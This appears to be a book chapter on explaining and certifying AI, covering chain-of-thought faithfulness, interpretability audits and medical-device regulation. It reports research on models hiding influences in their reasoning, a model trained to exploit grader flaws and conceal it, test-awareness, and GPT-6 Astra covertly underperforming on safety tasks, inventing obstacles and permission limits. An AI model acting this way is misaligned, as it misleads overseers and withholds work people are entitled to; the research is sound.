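A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes down intermediate steps can therefore build on them, as a person does with scratch paper. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Jason Wei and colleagues with showing that writing down these steps greatly improves performance on complex problems. Developers now train reasoning models to write long passages of such steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

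A chain of thought gives reasons in ordinary words, whereas a heat map only marks a region. A doctor could read that a model called a mole malignant because of its irregular border, look at the border, and disagree. But the chain of thought is itself an output of the network, and training mostly rewards it for leading to right answers, not for listing everything that influenced them. It can therefore be plausible but wrong, like von Osten's explanation that Hans had lost respect for ignorant questioners.

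### Slipping in a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test of faithfulness in 2023. They added misleading features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to the prompts for hard reasoning tasks. These features changed the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out a version of the test step by step. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours it. If the answer changes to that option, the hint has probably influenced the model, and a judge checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The score is

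faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether two reasoning models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

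Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, about a third of the total. The table gives the faithfulness rates of six of the models under two judging methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords as faithful and had three other models vote on the rest.

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and vote |
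|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The rates depend heavily on the method. Qwen3.5-27B looks almost perfectly faithful by one method, but by the other it leaves out the hint in nearly a third of cases. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is almost twice the figure from 2025, but the difference shouldn't be read as progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model itself may have changed. A model's size was almost unrelated to its rate.

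The kind of hint mattered more. By Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, the models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as their own choice in an earlier conversation. Users who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hint. A rough keyword count found a mention of it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers.

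If a model's explanation omits a hint that influenced its answer, the explanation is incomplete, but the steps it does contain may still have played a part. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Researchers therefore also test the reasoning itself by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. Young describes earlier experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which the effect varied widely between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the effect to task difficulty. A model may not need the written steps on an easy question, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The same paper notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do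 the task.

### Preferences in emails and notes

In the hint test, the cue is in the question, but a model that works as an agent, using tools to search files or read email, can pick up cues in many other places. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each of the 5,000 test prompts also contained evidence of the user's preferences, such as political ones. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

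For the answers that agreed with the preference, they then counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it, a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when evidence of the preference came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. Moving the evidence from the user's message to a tool result lowered the rate by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

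Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, though Gema and colleagues made this less likely by counting only cases in which the model took no firm side without the evidence. They measured what appeared in the reasoning, not whether the preference had caused each answer. Still, the direction of the result was the same in every model, and a second judge from a different developer reproduced it. For a hospital, this would mean that a chain of thought is least informative when the model draws on a long patient record, where a spurious cue would be hardest to spot by eye.

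### Features and circuits

Researchers can study a model without relying on its own account by examining its activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes a text. Each step produces thousands of these numbers, and one number rarely corresponds to a single thing a person could name, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that appear with something recognisable, such as Russian text. A circuit is a chain of features in which earlier ones strengthen or weaken later ones, leading to the model's output.

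The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations, a, as a sum of patterns from a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text, and b is a constant. Training reduces the error of the sum while keeping almost all the strengths at zero, so a few patterns must account for each list. A person or another language model then reads the texts in which a pattern is strongest and names the pattern. Training does not require the patterns to match human concepts or to be the ones the model uses.

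Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line.

In a later example, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A circuit diagram showed that a feature for "ends in 91" became active while the model was still reading the question and outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The model had worked out the answer before the tool returned its result, and it largely ignored the tool.

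### An audit that worked

The calculator example comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method describes activations in sentences rather than as a list of features. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

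The method helped researchers find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence for the method because the descriptions led to a guess that the researchers could check independently.

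They also ran an audit with a known answer. An earlier Anthropic team had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The model had learned of these flaws from documents about a fictitious Oxford study. An AI agent questioned the model, inspected it with various tools and wrote a report. The agent succeeded if its report identified the common motive behind the odd behaviours.

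Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other tools for reading activations. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive.

The improvement is large, but more than four in five of these audits still failed. The result also depended on which layer the researchers read, since descriptions from a later layer did not mention the scoring program. The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

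The same method suggests that Claude sometimes recognises when it is being tested. The descriptions of Claude's activations indicated that it recognised a test in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check this directly, but the measure generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. If a model behaves differently when its activations indicate a test, its test results may not predict its behaviour in use.

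### Where simpler methods did better

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could beat a linear probe at detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open language model, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training examples. A linear probe is a simple method that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. The researchers used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 of a different kind for the hardest test.

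The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single feature from the sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features passed the internal test but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one applied to the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction lacked information necessary for the task. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

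However, the probe shows only that the activations contain information about harmful intent. It does not explain how the model uses that information. The autoencoder did expose a spurious cue. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned the formatting rather than the intent. The researchers removed this difference before the comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could identify such cues about as well as autoencoders.

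Audits from the outside also compare well with audits that examine a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. Adding the most effective tool, which generated many varied prompts and collected the responses, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any.

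Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined odd behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, the open model Gemma 3 misread a short program that draws random numbers, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. This edit revealed that the names were a spurious cue, without any examination of the model's internals.

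The researchers then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools they tested for reading activations, which included sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, improved its predictions. The texts from natural language autoencoders usually described both the cue and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Three of the four researchers had helped develop natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They did not let the agent run the edit, which would have given it the answer. In practice a developer can run it, and a full investigation of one behaviour costs about one or two dollars.

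### How much do these accounts cover?

The available figures describe how much of the activations a tool can rebuild, not what share of a model's behaviour it explains. For natural language autoencoders, the measure is

share of variation explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations / variation of the original activations)

Their score is between 0.6 and 0.8, but the missing part could contain whatever determined a particular answer, so the score does not mean that they explain 60% to 80% of what a model does. A tool can also score well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of them explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of their true features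 to check against.

### A measured failure with no known cause

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed that on safety research the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that in most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and that the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

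*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account by IT之家 of an OpenAI report, describes a test using matched programming tasks. The researchers kept the technical content the same and changed only names, comments and documentation, so that a task looked like either safety research or capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Because the work was otherwise the same, the result is strong evidence that the framing changed GPT-6 Astra's performance.

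The researchers then removed attempts step by step, according to what the model had written.

| Attempts included | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| No explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also no stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also no expression of ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 points |

So the chain of thought usually contained a sign of the problem but not the decision. Someone who searched it for admissions would have missed most of the gap. Ethical doubt is a better warning sign, but it may not cause the gap, because the attempts that contain it may also involve the most sensitive tasks. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, and the company found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research.

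OpenAI also searched the model's training for the source of the fault. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, where one of the automatic graders tended to score covert withholding above both open refusal and full help. In a separate stage of training, one dataset made the model more likely to invent limits on its permissions. The gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted the weight changes associated with that dataset from the finished model. But further experiments did not show that the dataset could produce the behaviour by itself, and OpenAI could not establish the exact cause.

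## Why are systems that cannot be explained hard to certify?

Opaque systems are hard to certify because the people who certify them have little to go on except test results, and tests reveal little about rare failures or unfamiliar conditions. The argument has five premises:

1. Certifying a system means vouching for its behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested.
2. For ordinary engineered systems, people can do this because they can trace each part to a requirement and know the mechanism by which it works.
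3. An opaque network offers neither traceable requirements nor a known mechanism.
4. Testing therefore has to carry the whole weight.
5. Testing cannot carry it when failures are rare or conditions change.

If all five are true, nobody can properly certify an opaque network for a use where a rare failure would be disastrous or conditions will change. The network might still be safe, but nobody would have enough evidence to show that it is.

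### Tracing code to requirements

An opaque network lacks the links between requirements and code that developers use to certify aviation software. United States regulations require aircraft equipment to perform its intended functions under all foreseeable operating conditions. *AFE 87* (2020), a report by aircraft makers, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration for the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, describes how developers show that software does this. They write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link each requirement to the code that implements it. They also check that every piece of code serves a requirement. Together, these checks support the claim that the software does what it should and nothing else. A program that read the hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray would fail the second check, because no requirement would call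 for that code.

Neither check works on a neural network, because nobody can trace its weights back to requirements. The requirements are also incomplete, since nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. Training examples take the place of a specification, but they may not represent all the conditions of use. AVSI concluded in 2020 that existing tools and processes could not certify safety-critical systems that contain neural networks.

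Traceability gives good reasons for confidence, but it doesn't measure how safe the software is. Aviation safety assessors assign no failure rate to software. They assume that sufficiently strict development has kept dangerous design errors out. So premise 2 is true of ordinary software only in the modest sense that people can inspect the design and argue about it, as Uber's safety reviewers could have done with the rule that delayed braking.

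### What a test without failures shows

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the chance of n trials without a failure is 5%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be above 95%. The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 case in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

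The same formula gives the chance that a rare trigger, such as an unusual implant, never appears in the test.

| Cases tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a trigger present in 1 case in 10,000 never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Suppose a network always fails when an image contains a certain trigger, which appears in about one in 10,000 images. There is a 37% chance that a test of 10,000 random images will not include the trigger, and so will not reveal the fault. If hospitals then use the network on a million images a year, it will fail about 100 times a year.

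Many medical tests are much smaller than this. When Winkler and colleagues photographed moles with ink around them, the network found all 23 melanomas. The upper bound on the miss rate for 23 trials is 12%, so the network could still miss about one melanoma in eight. Only patients who have the disease count towards this bound. If 1% of patients have it, a tester needs about three million patients to collect 30,000 cases.

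These figures assume that the test cases are independent and drawn in the same way as the cases in use. Thirty thousand frames from ten videos provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials. If a hospital buys a new type of scanner after the test, the bound does not apply to images from it. Because of underspecification, the bound does not apply to a retrained model either.

Testers cannot cover every change in conditions in advance. AVSI lists rain, icing, snow, dust, viewing angles, lighting and worn sensors among the conditions that an automated flight system may face. If ten conditions can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 30,000 times would take about 31 million trials. A developer who knows how a system works can sometimes show that most combinations don't affect it, but the developer of an opaque network has to test them.

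### Failure rates too low to measure

Flight-control software has to be far more reliable than 1 failure in 10,000. In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

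Testing can still take far too long when developers fix faults as they find them and project how reliability will improve. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another idea is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. If two programs failed together once in 10 million hours instead, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Groups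 of neural networks have the same problem, and AVSI saw no clear way to make networks independent enough for voting to work.

All this shows that testing cannot replace the other grounds for confidence when the required failure rate is extremely low. It applies to ordinary software too, so it is not evidence that networks are less reliable. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a driver-assistance specialist working towards 10⁻⁸ failures per hour said that assurance methods lag two, three or four steps behind deployment.

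Medical diagnosis is an easier case. Radiologists aren't expected to limit their errors to one in a billion readings, and a computer can run through an archive of old images quickly. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. The tester still needs the right answer for every case, and finding it usually takes longer than running the software. So premise 5 is much weaker for common diagnostic errors than for flight control, as long as the conditions stay the same.

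### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London objected that medicine often accepts treatments without knowing their mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet sure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because their theory of cancer predicted that this would reduce recurrences, until trials showed the theory was false. London thinks patients will suffer if doctors reject a more accurate model because nobody can explain it. On this view, regulators should limit each model to the tasks for which developers have tested it, require trials against standard care, and keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

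This weakens premise 2, because it shows that a trial can justify trust in a treatment whose mechanism is unknown. But doctors can learn more about future patients from a drug trial than from a test of a model. A pill has the same contents everywhere, and human bodies work in much the same way across hospitals. A model's input also depends on the scanner, the software that processes the image and the habits of the staff, any of which can change within months. For example, scale bars in photographs made a skin-cancer product flag every benign mole in the worst case.

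An adversary makes the difference larger, because the 3/n rule assumes that chance selects the cases. If a network fails on a pattern that occurs in 1 image in 10,000, an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle and make the network fail every time. The closest parallel in medicine is antibiotic resistance, which also makes old trials a poor guide.

Drug trials are also weak evidence about rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Doctors often discover rare side effects only after approval. London's reply therefore does not refute premise 5 for rare failures, though continued monitoring can limit the damage.

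Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, respond differently to the charge that preferring explainable systems leads to avoidable deaths. They point out that clinicians may prefer systems they can understand to more accurate opaque ones, and a more accurate model helps nobody if doctors ignore it. Blackman, in a 2025 review of arguments on both sides, found a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that nobody can explain.

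### Human experts are opaque too

Another reply is that society certifies doctors and pilots without knowing how their brains reach a decision. Experts can give reasons, but they may have made them up after deciding. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals also routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction, and underestimate statistical methods.

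This also weakens premise 2, because people evidently accept grounds for trust other than a known mechanism. We trust human experts partly because we have long experience of how people with similar training behave and fail. We have much less such experience with neural networks, and they can fail in ways very unlike humans. A radiologist would not diagnose pneumonia from the metal token on the film. If a thousand hospitals install the same network, they will also all have the same fault, whereas mistakes vary from doctor to doctor.

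Comparing networks with humans is still useful for setting the standard. A diagnostic network does not have to be perfect, and a trial can measure whether it makes fewer common errors than doctors do. Such a trial does not show how the network will behave when conditions change, whereas experience with human experts is most helpful for predicting how they will behave then.

### Proofs and monitors

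Besides testing an opaque network, developers can sometimes prove mathematically that its output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. AVSI describes Reluplex, a method that researchers used on small networks designed to prevent collisions between aircraft. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 internal units. Later methods were much faster, but as of 2020 nobody had shown that they would work on real systems. Networks that process images are far larger, and it is hard even to state what a proof about them should show, because engineers can't define every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian the way they can define two aircraft being too close.

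Another option is to certify a simpler program that monitors the network. If the monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching an unsafe state, it switches control to a conventional backup. Developers can trace the monitor and the backup to requirements in the usual way, so the aircraft's safety no longer depends entirely on the network. The monitor might not be able to detect whether the network has misidentified an object, but it can check that the aircraft keeps a safe distance from everything.

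Both options weaken premise 4, that certification must depend entirely on testing. The monitor helps only if it can detect danger without the network, early enough for the backup to act. This is possible for some flight functions but much harder for a network that detects tumours, because a simple program that could reliably spot a missed tumour would make the network unnecessary. A doctor can act as the monitor, but in Jabbour's trial biased models lowered the accuracy of the clinicians who used them.

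### The asthma rule

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts most of the argument. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she recommends using models that people can read from the start. This does not challenge the five premises, but it avoids their conclusion, because a certifier who can read the model does not have to rely on tests alone.

The best-known example is the pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the project team judged the networks too risky to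 use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

The reason came from a third kind of model, which learned rules that people could read. One rule revealed the asthma pattern, which arose because patients with asthma usually received intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they worried that a network might have learned other dangerous patterns they did not know about. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment, and the network might then have recommended against admitting them. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see and change its weight for asthma.

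Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project, with records of 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature and from selected pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each xⱼ is a feature such as age, and each fⱼ is a curve showing how that feature raises or lowers the risk. Pairs of features appear as heat maps. The model had 56 such parts, so a doctor could look through all of them and delete or redraw any that seemed dangerous.

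The new model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they also got earlier or more intensive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based model had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The team's worry about unknown problems was therefore reasonable.

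London draws a different lesson from this case. He argues that the model correctly predicts who will die under standard care, and that the mistake is to use it to decide who needs that care. Caruana partly agrees. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unedited model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. But being able to read the model helped people notice the danger of using it for treatment decisions, which a high AUC would not have revealed.

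Even a readable model does not explain why a feature predicts death. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations and can change when researchers add or remove other features. Their model showed small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86, and they could not tell whether these reflected retirement, different treatment of the very old, or a quirk of the model. Readability therefore fills only part of the gap described in premise 3, because a certifier can see how the model uses each feature but needs medical knowledge to judge whether that use is safe.

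### Does readability cost accuracy?

On data with named features, such as age and blood pressure, readable models seem to lose little or no accuracy compared with opaque ones. Caruana and colleagues compared three readable models with two opaque methods that each combine many simpler models. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUCs.

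| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Separate curves | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The model with curves and pairs did best on the first task and was almost as good as the best model on the second. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so the new readable model roughly matched them. On the other pneumonia dataset, the networks had beaten logistic regression by 0.09, so the 1990s team gave up a meaningful amount of accuracy there because the readable methods of the time were not good enough.

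Rudin gives similar examples. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Long forms are also more likely to contain errors. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but readable models helped the team find errors in the data and improve its predictions.

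Rudin also suggests why accurate, readable models may be common. If many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Underspecification makes it hard to know which model a developer has ended up with, but by this argument it also improves the chance of finding a readable one. The argument is plausible, but a particular task may still have no model that is both accurate and readable.

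The evidence is weaker for images. Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the head or throat of a particular kind of sparrow, and add up the similarities. Rudin reports that they were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but opaque layers calculate how similar they are, so two patches of lung might match because they came from the same scanner. Rudin's evidence does not cover language models. Much of the evidence also comes from people who develop readable models. Rudin argues, however, that researchers usually have the opposite incentive, because journals prefer papers that report large gains from new methods.

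If no readable model is good enough, a developer might offer post-hoc explanations. Rudin objects that these can never match the model perfectly, because a perfect explanation would be the model itself. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* counters that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding and the accuracy of clinicians who work with AI. That would weaken premise 3 a little. But an approximation that fits the tested cases may fail on the untested ones, which a certifier has to vouch for.

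Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A regulator could then see how much accuracy the opaque model adds and decide whether the gain is worth the difficulty of certifying the model.

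## How do regulators approve medical AI they cannot fully explain?

Regulators approve medical AI mainly on test results, much as they approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires manufacturers to explain why a network gave a particular answer. Regulators in both ask what data the network was trained on, how it performed on other patients, what users need to know, and how the manufacturer will handle changes. But the published evidence on these points is limited for most devices on the American market.

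### Does the software need approval?

An American manufacturer must first find out whether its software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts software for clinicians that meets four criteria, listed in Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must be intended to support clinicians or give them recommendations, and must let them independently review the basis for those recommendations.

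The FDA regulates a network that reads X-rays, however well its outputs can be explained, because it fails the first of these criteria. Software that works from a patient's age and medical history can avoid FDA review if clinicians can see the reasons for its advice. Explanation can therefore help exempt such software from review under American law, but it is not a condition of approval. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) notes that the FDA still considers whether the clinician can understand the basis of a recommendation, AI-generated or not.

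In January 2026 the FDA widened the exemption in practice. It said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the new guidance also dropped a discussion of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically. That discussion had been used to help determine whether software merely supports a clinician. Dropping it is hard to reconcile with Jabbour's trial, in which biased models misled clinicians even when heat maps showed what was wrong.

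### Three routes to the market

Software that counts as a medical device usually reaches the market by one of three routes, depending on its risk and whether something similar is already on sale.

| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer must show | Plan for monitoring after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to one already on the market | It is substantially equivalent to that device | Generally not required |
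| De Novo | New type, low or moderate risk | It is reasonably safe and effective | May become a rule for the device type |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | It is reasonably safe and effective, usually with more clinical evidence | May be a condition of approval |

Of the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to the end of 2025, 1,376 (96%) went through the 510(k) route and about three quarters were for radiology, according to an analysis reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The FDA can find an AI device equivalent to one without AI if the two have the same intended use and the AI doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA compares what the devices do and how well they do it, so two equivalent devices may work in completely different ways inside.

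De Novo applications are few, but they matter because each one can set rules for later devices of the same type. One example is software that searches for signs of disease in pictures of the gut taken by a swallowed capsule camera. The FDA first classified such software in December 2023. On 30 November 2026 it wrote the classification into its regulations, with special controls against risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). Later manufacturers can use the 510(k) route but must meet those controls.

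### What evidence the FDA wants

The FDA gives its most detailed advice on evidence in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers the whole life of a device, from design to monitoring after sale. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft was a second-tier priority for the agency in fiscal 2026 and a top priority for fiscal 2027. It was still a draft in October 2026. Even the final version will only make recommendations, so a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law.

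The FDA's draft warns that a model can learn spurious cues, which are features of a scanner, a clinic or a group of patients that have little to do with the disease. It gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. If the test data contain the same cue, the fault is hard to find. The FDA therefore recommends taking test data from different sites than the training data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that developers not see the test data, and that they finalise the plan for analysing the results before the study starts.

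These recommendations would have exposed the flaw in a network like Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector, which did much worse at a new group of hospitals. They would not expose the flaw in a network that detects collapsed lungs by recognizing the tube used to treat them, because all three test sites would use tubes.

The draft also calls for separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. A network can perform well on average but poorly in one of these groups. But unless the manufacturer makes a claim about a group, the draft calls only for a reasonable number of patients in it. Suppose a group includes 50 patients with the disease, and a network detects it in 45 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%, so the network could be missing anywhere from about one in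 25 patients with the disease to one in five.

Some devices refuse to process low-quality images. According to the draft, this can make a network look better than it is, because the rejected images may be the difficult ones. The FDA recommends counting the images a device rejects and recalculating the results as if it had got all of them wrong. If a device rejects 20% of images and is right on 95% of the rest, its worst-case accuracy is 76%. This check would have been useful for Google's eye-screening system, which rejected 21% of the images from Thai clinics.

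For devices that help doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. This is better than testing the network alone, because it measures how doctors use the network's advice. But a study with an accurate network can't show what doctors will do after the network starts to fail.

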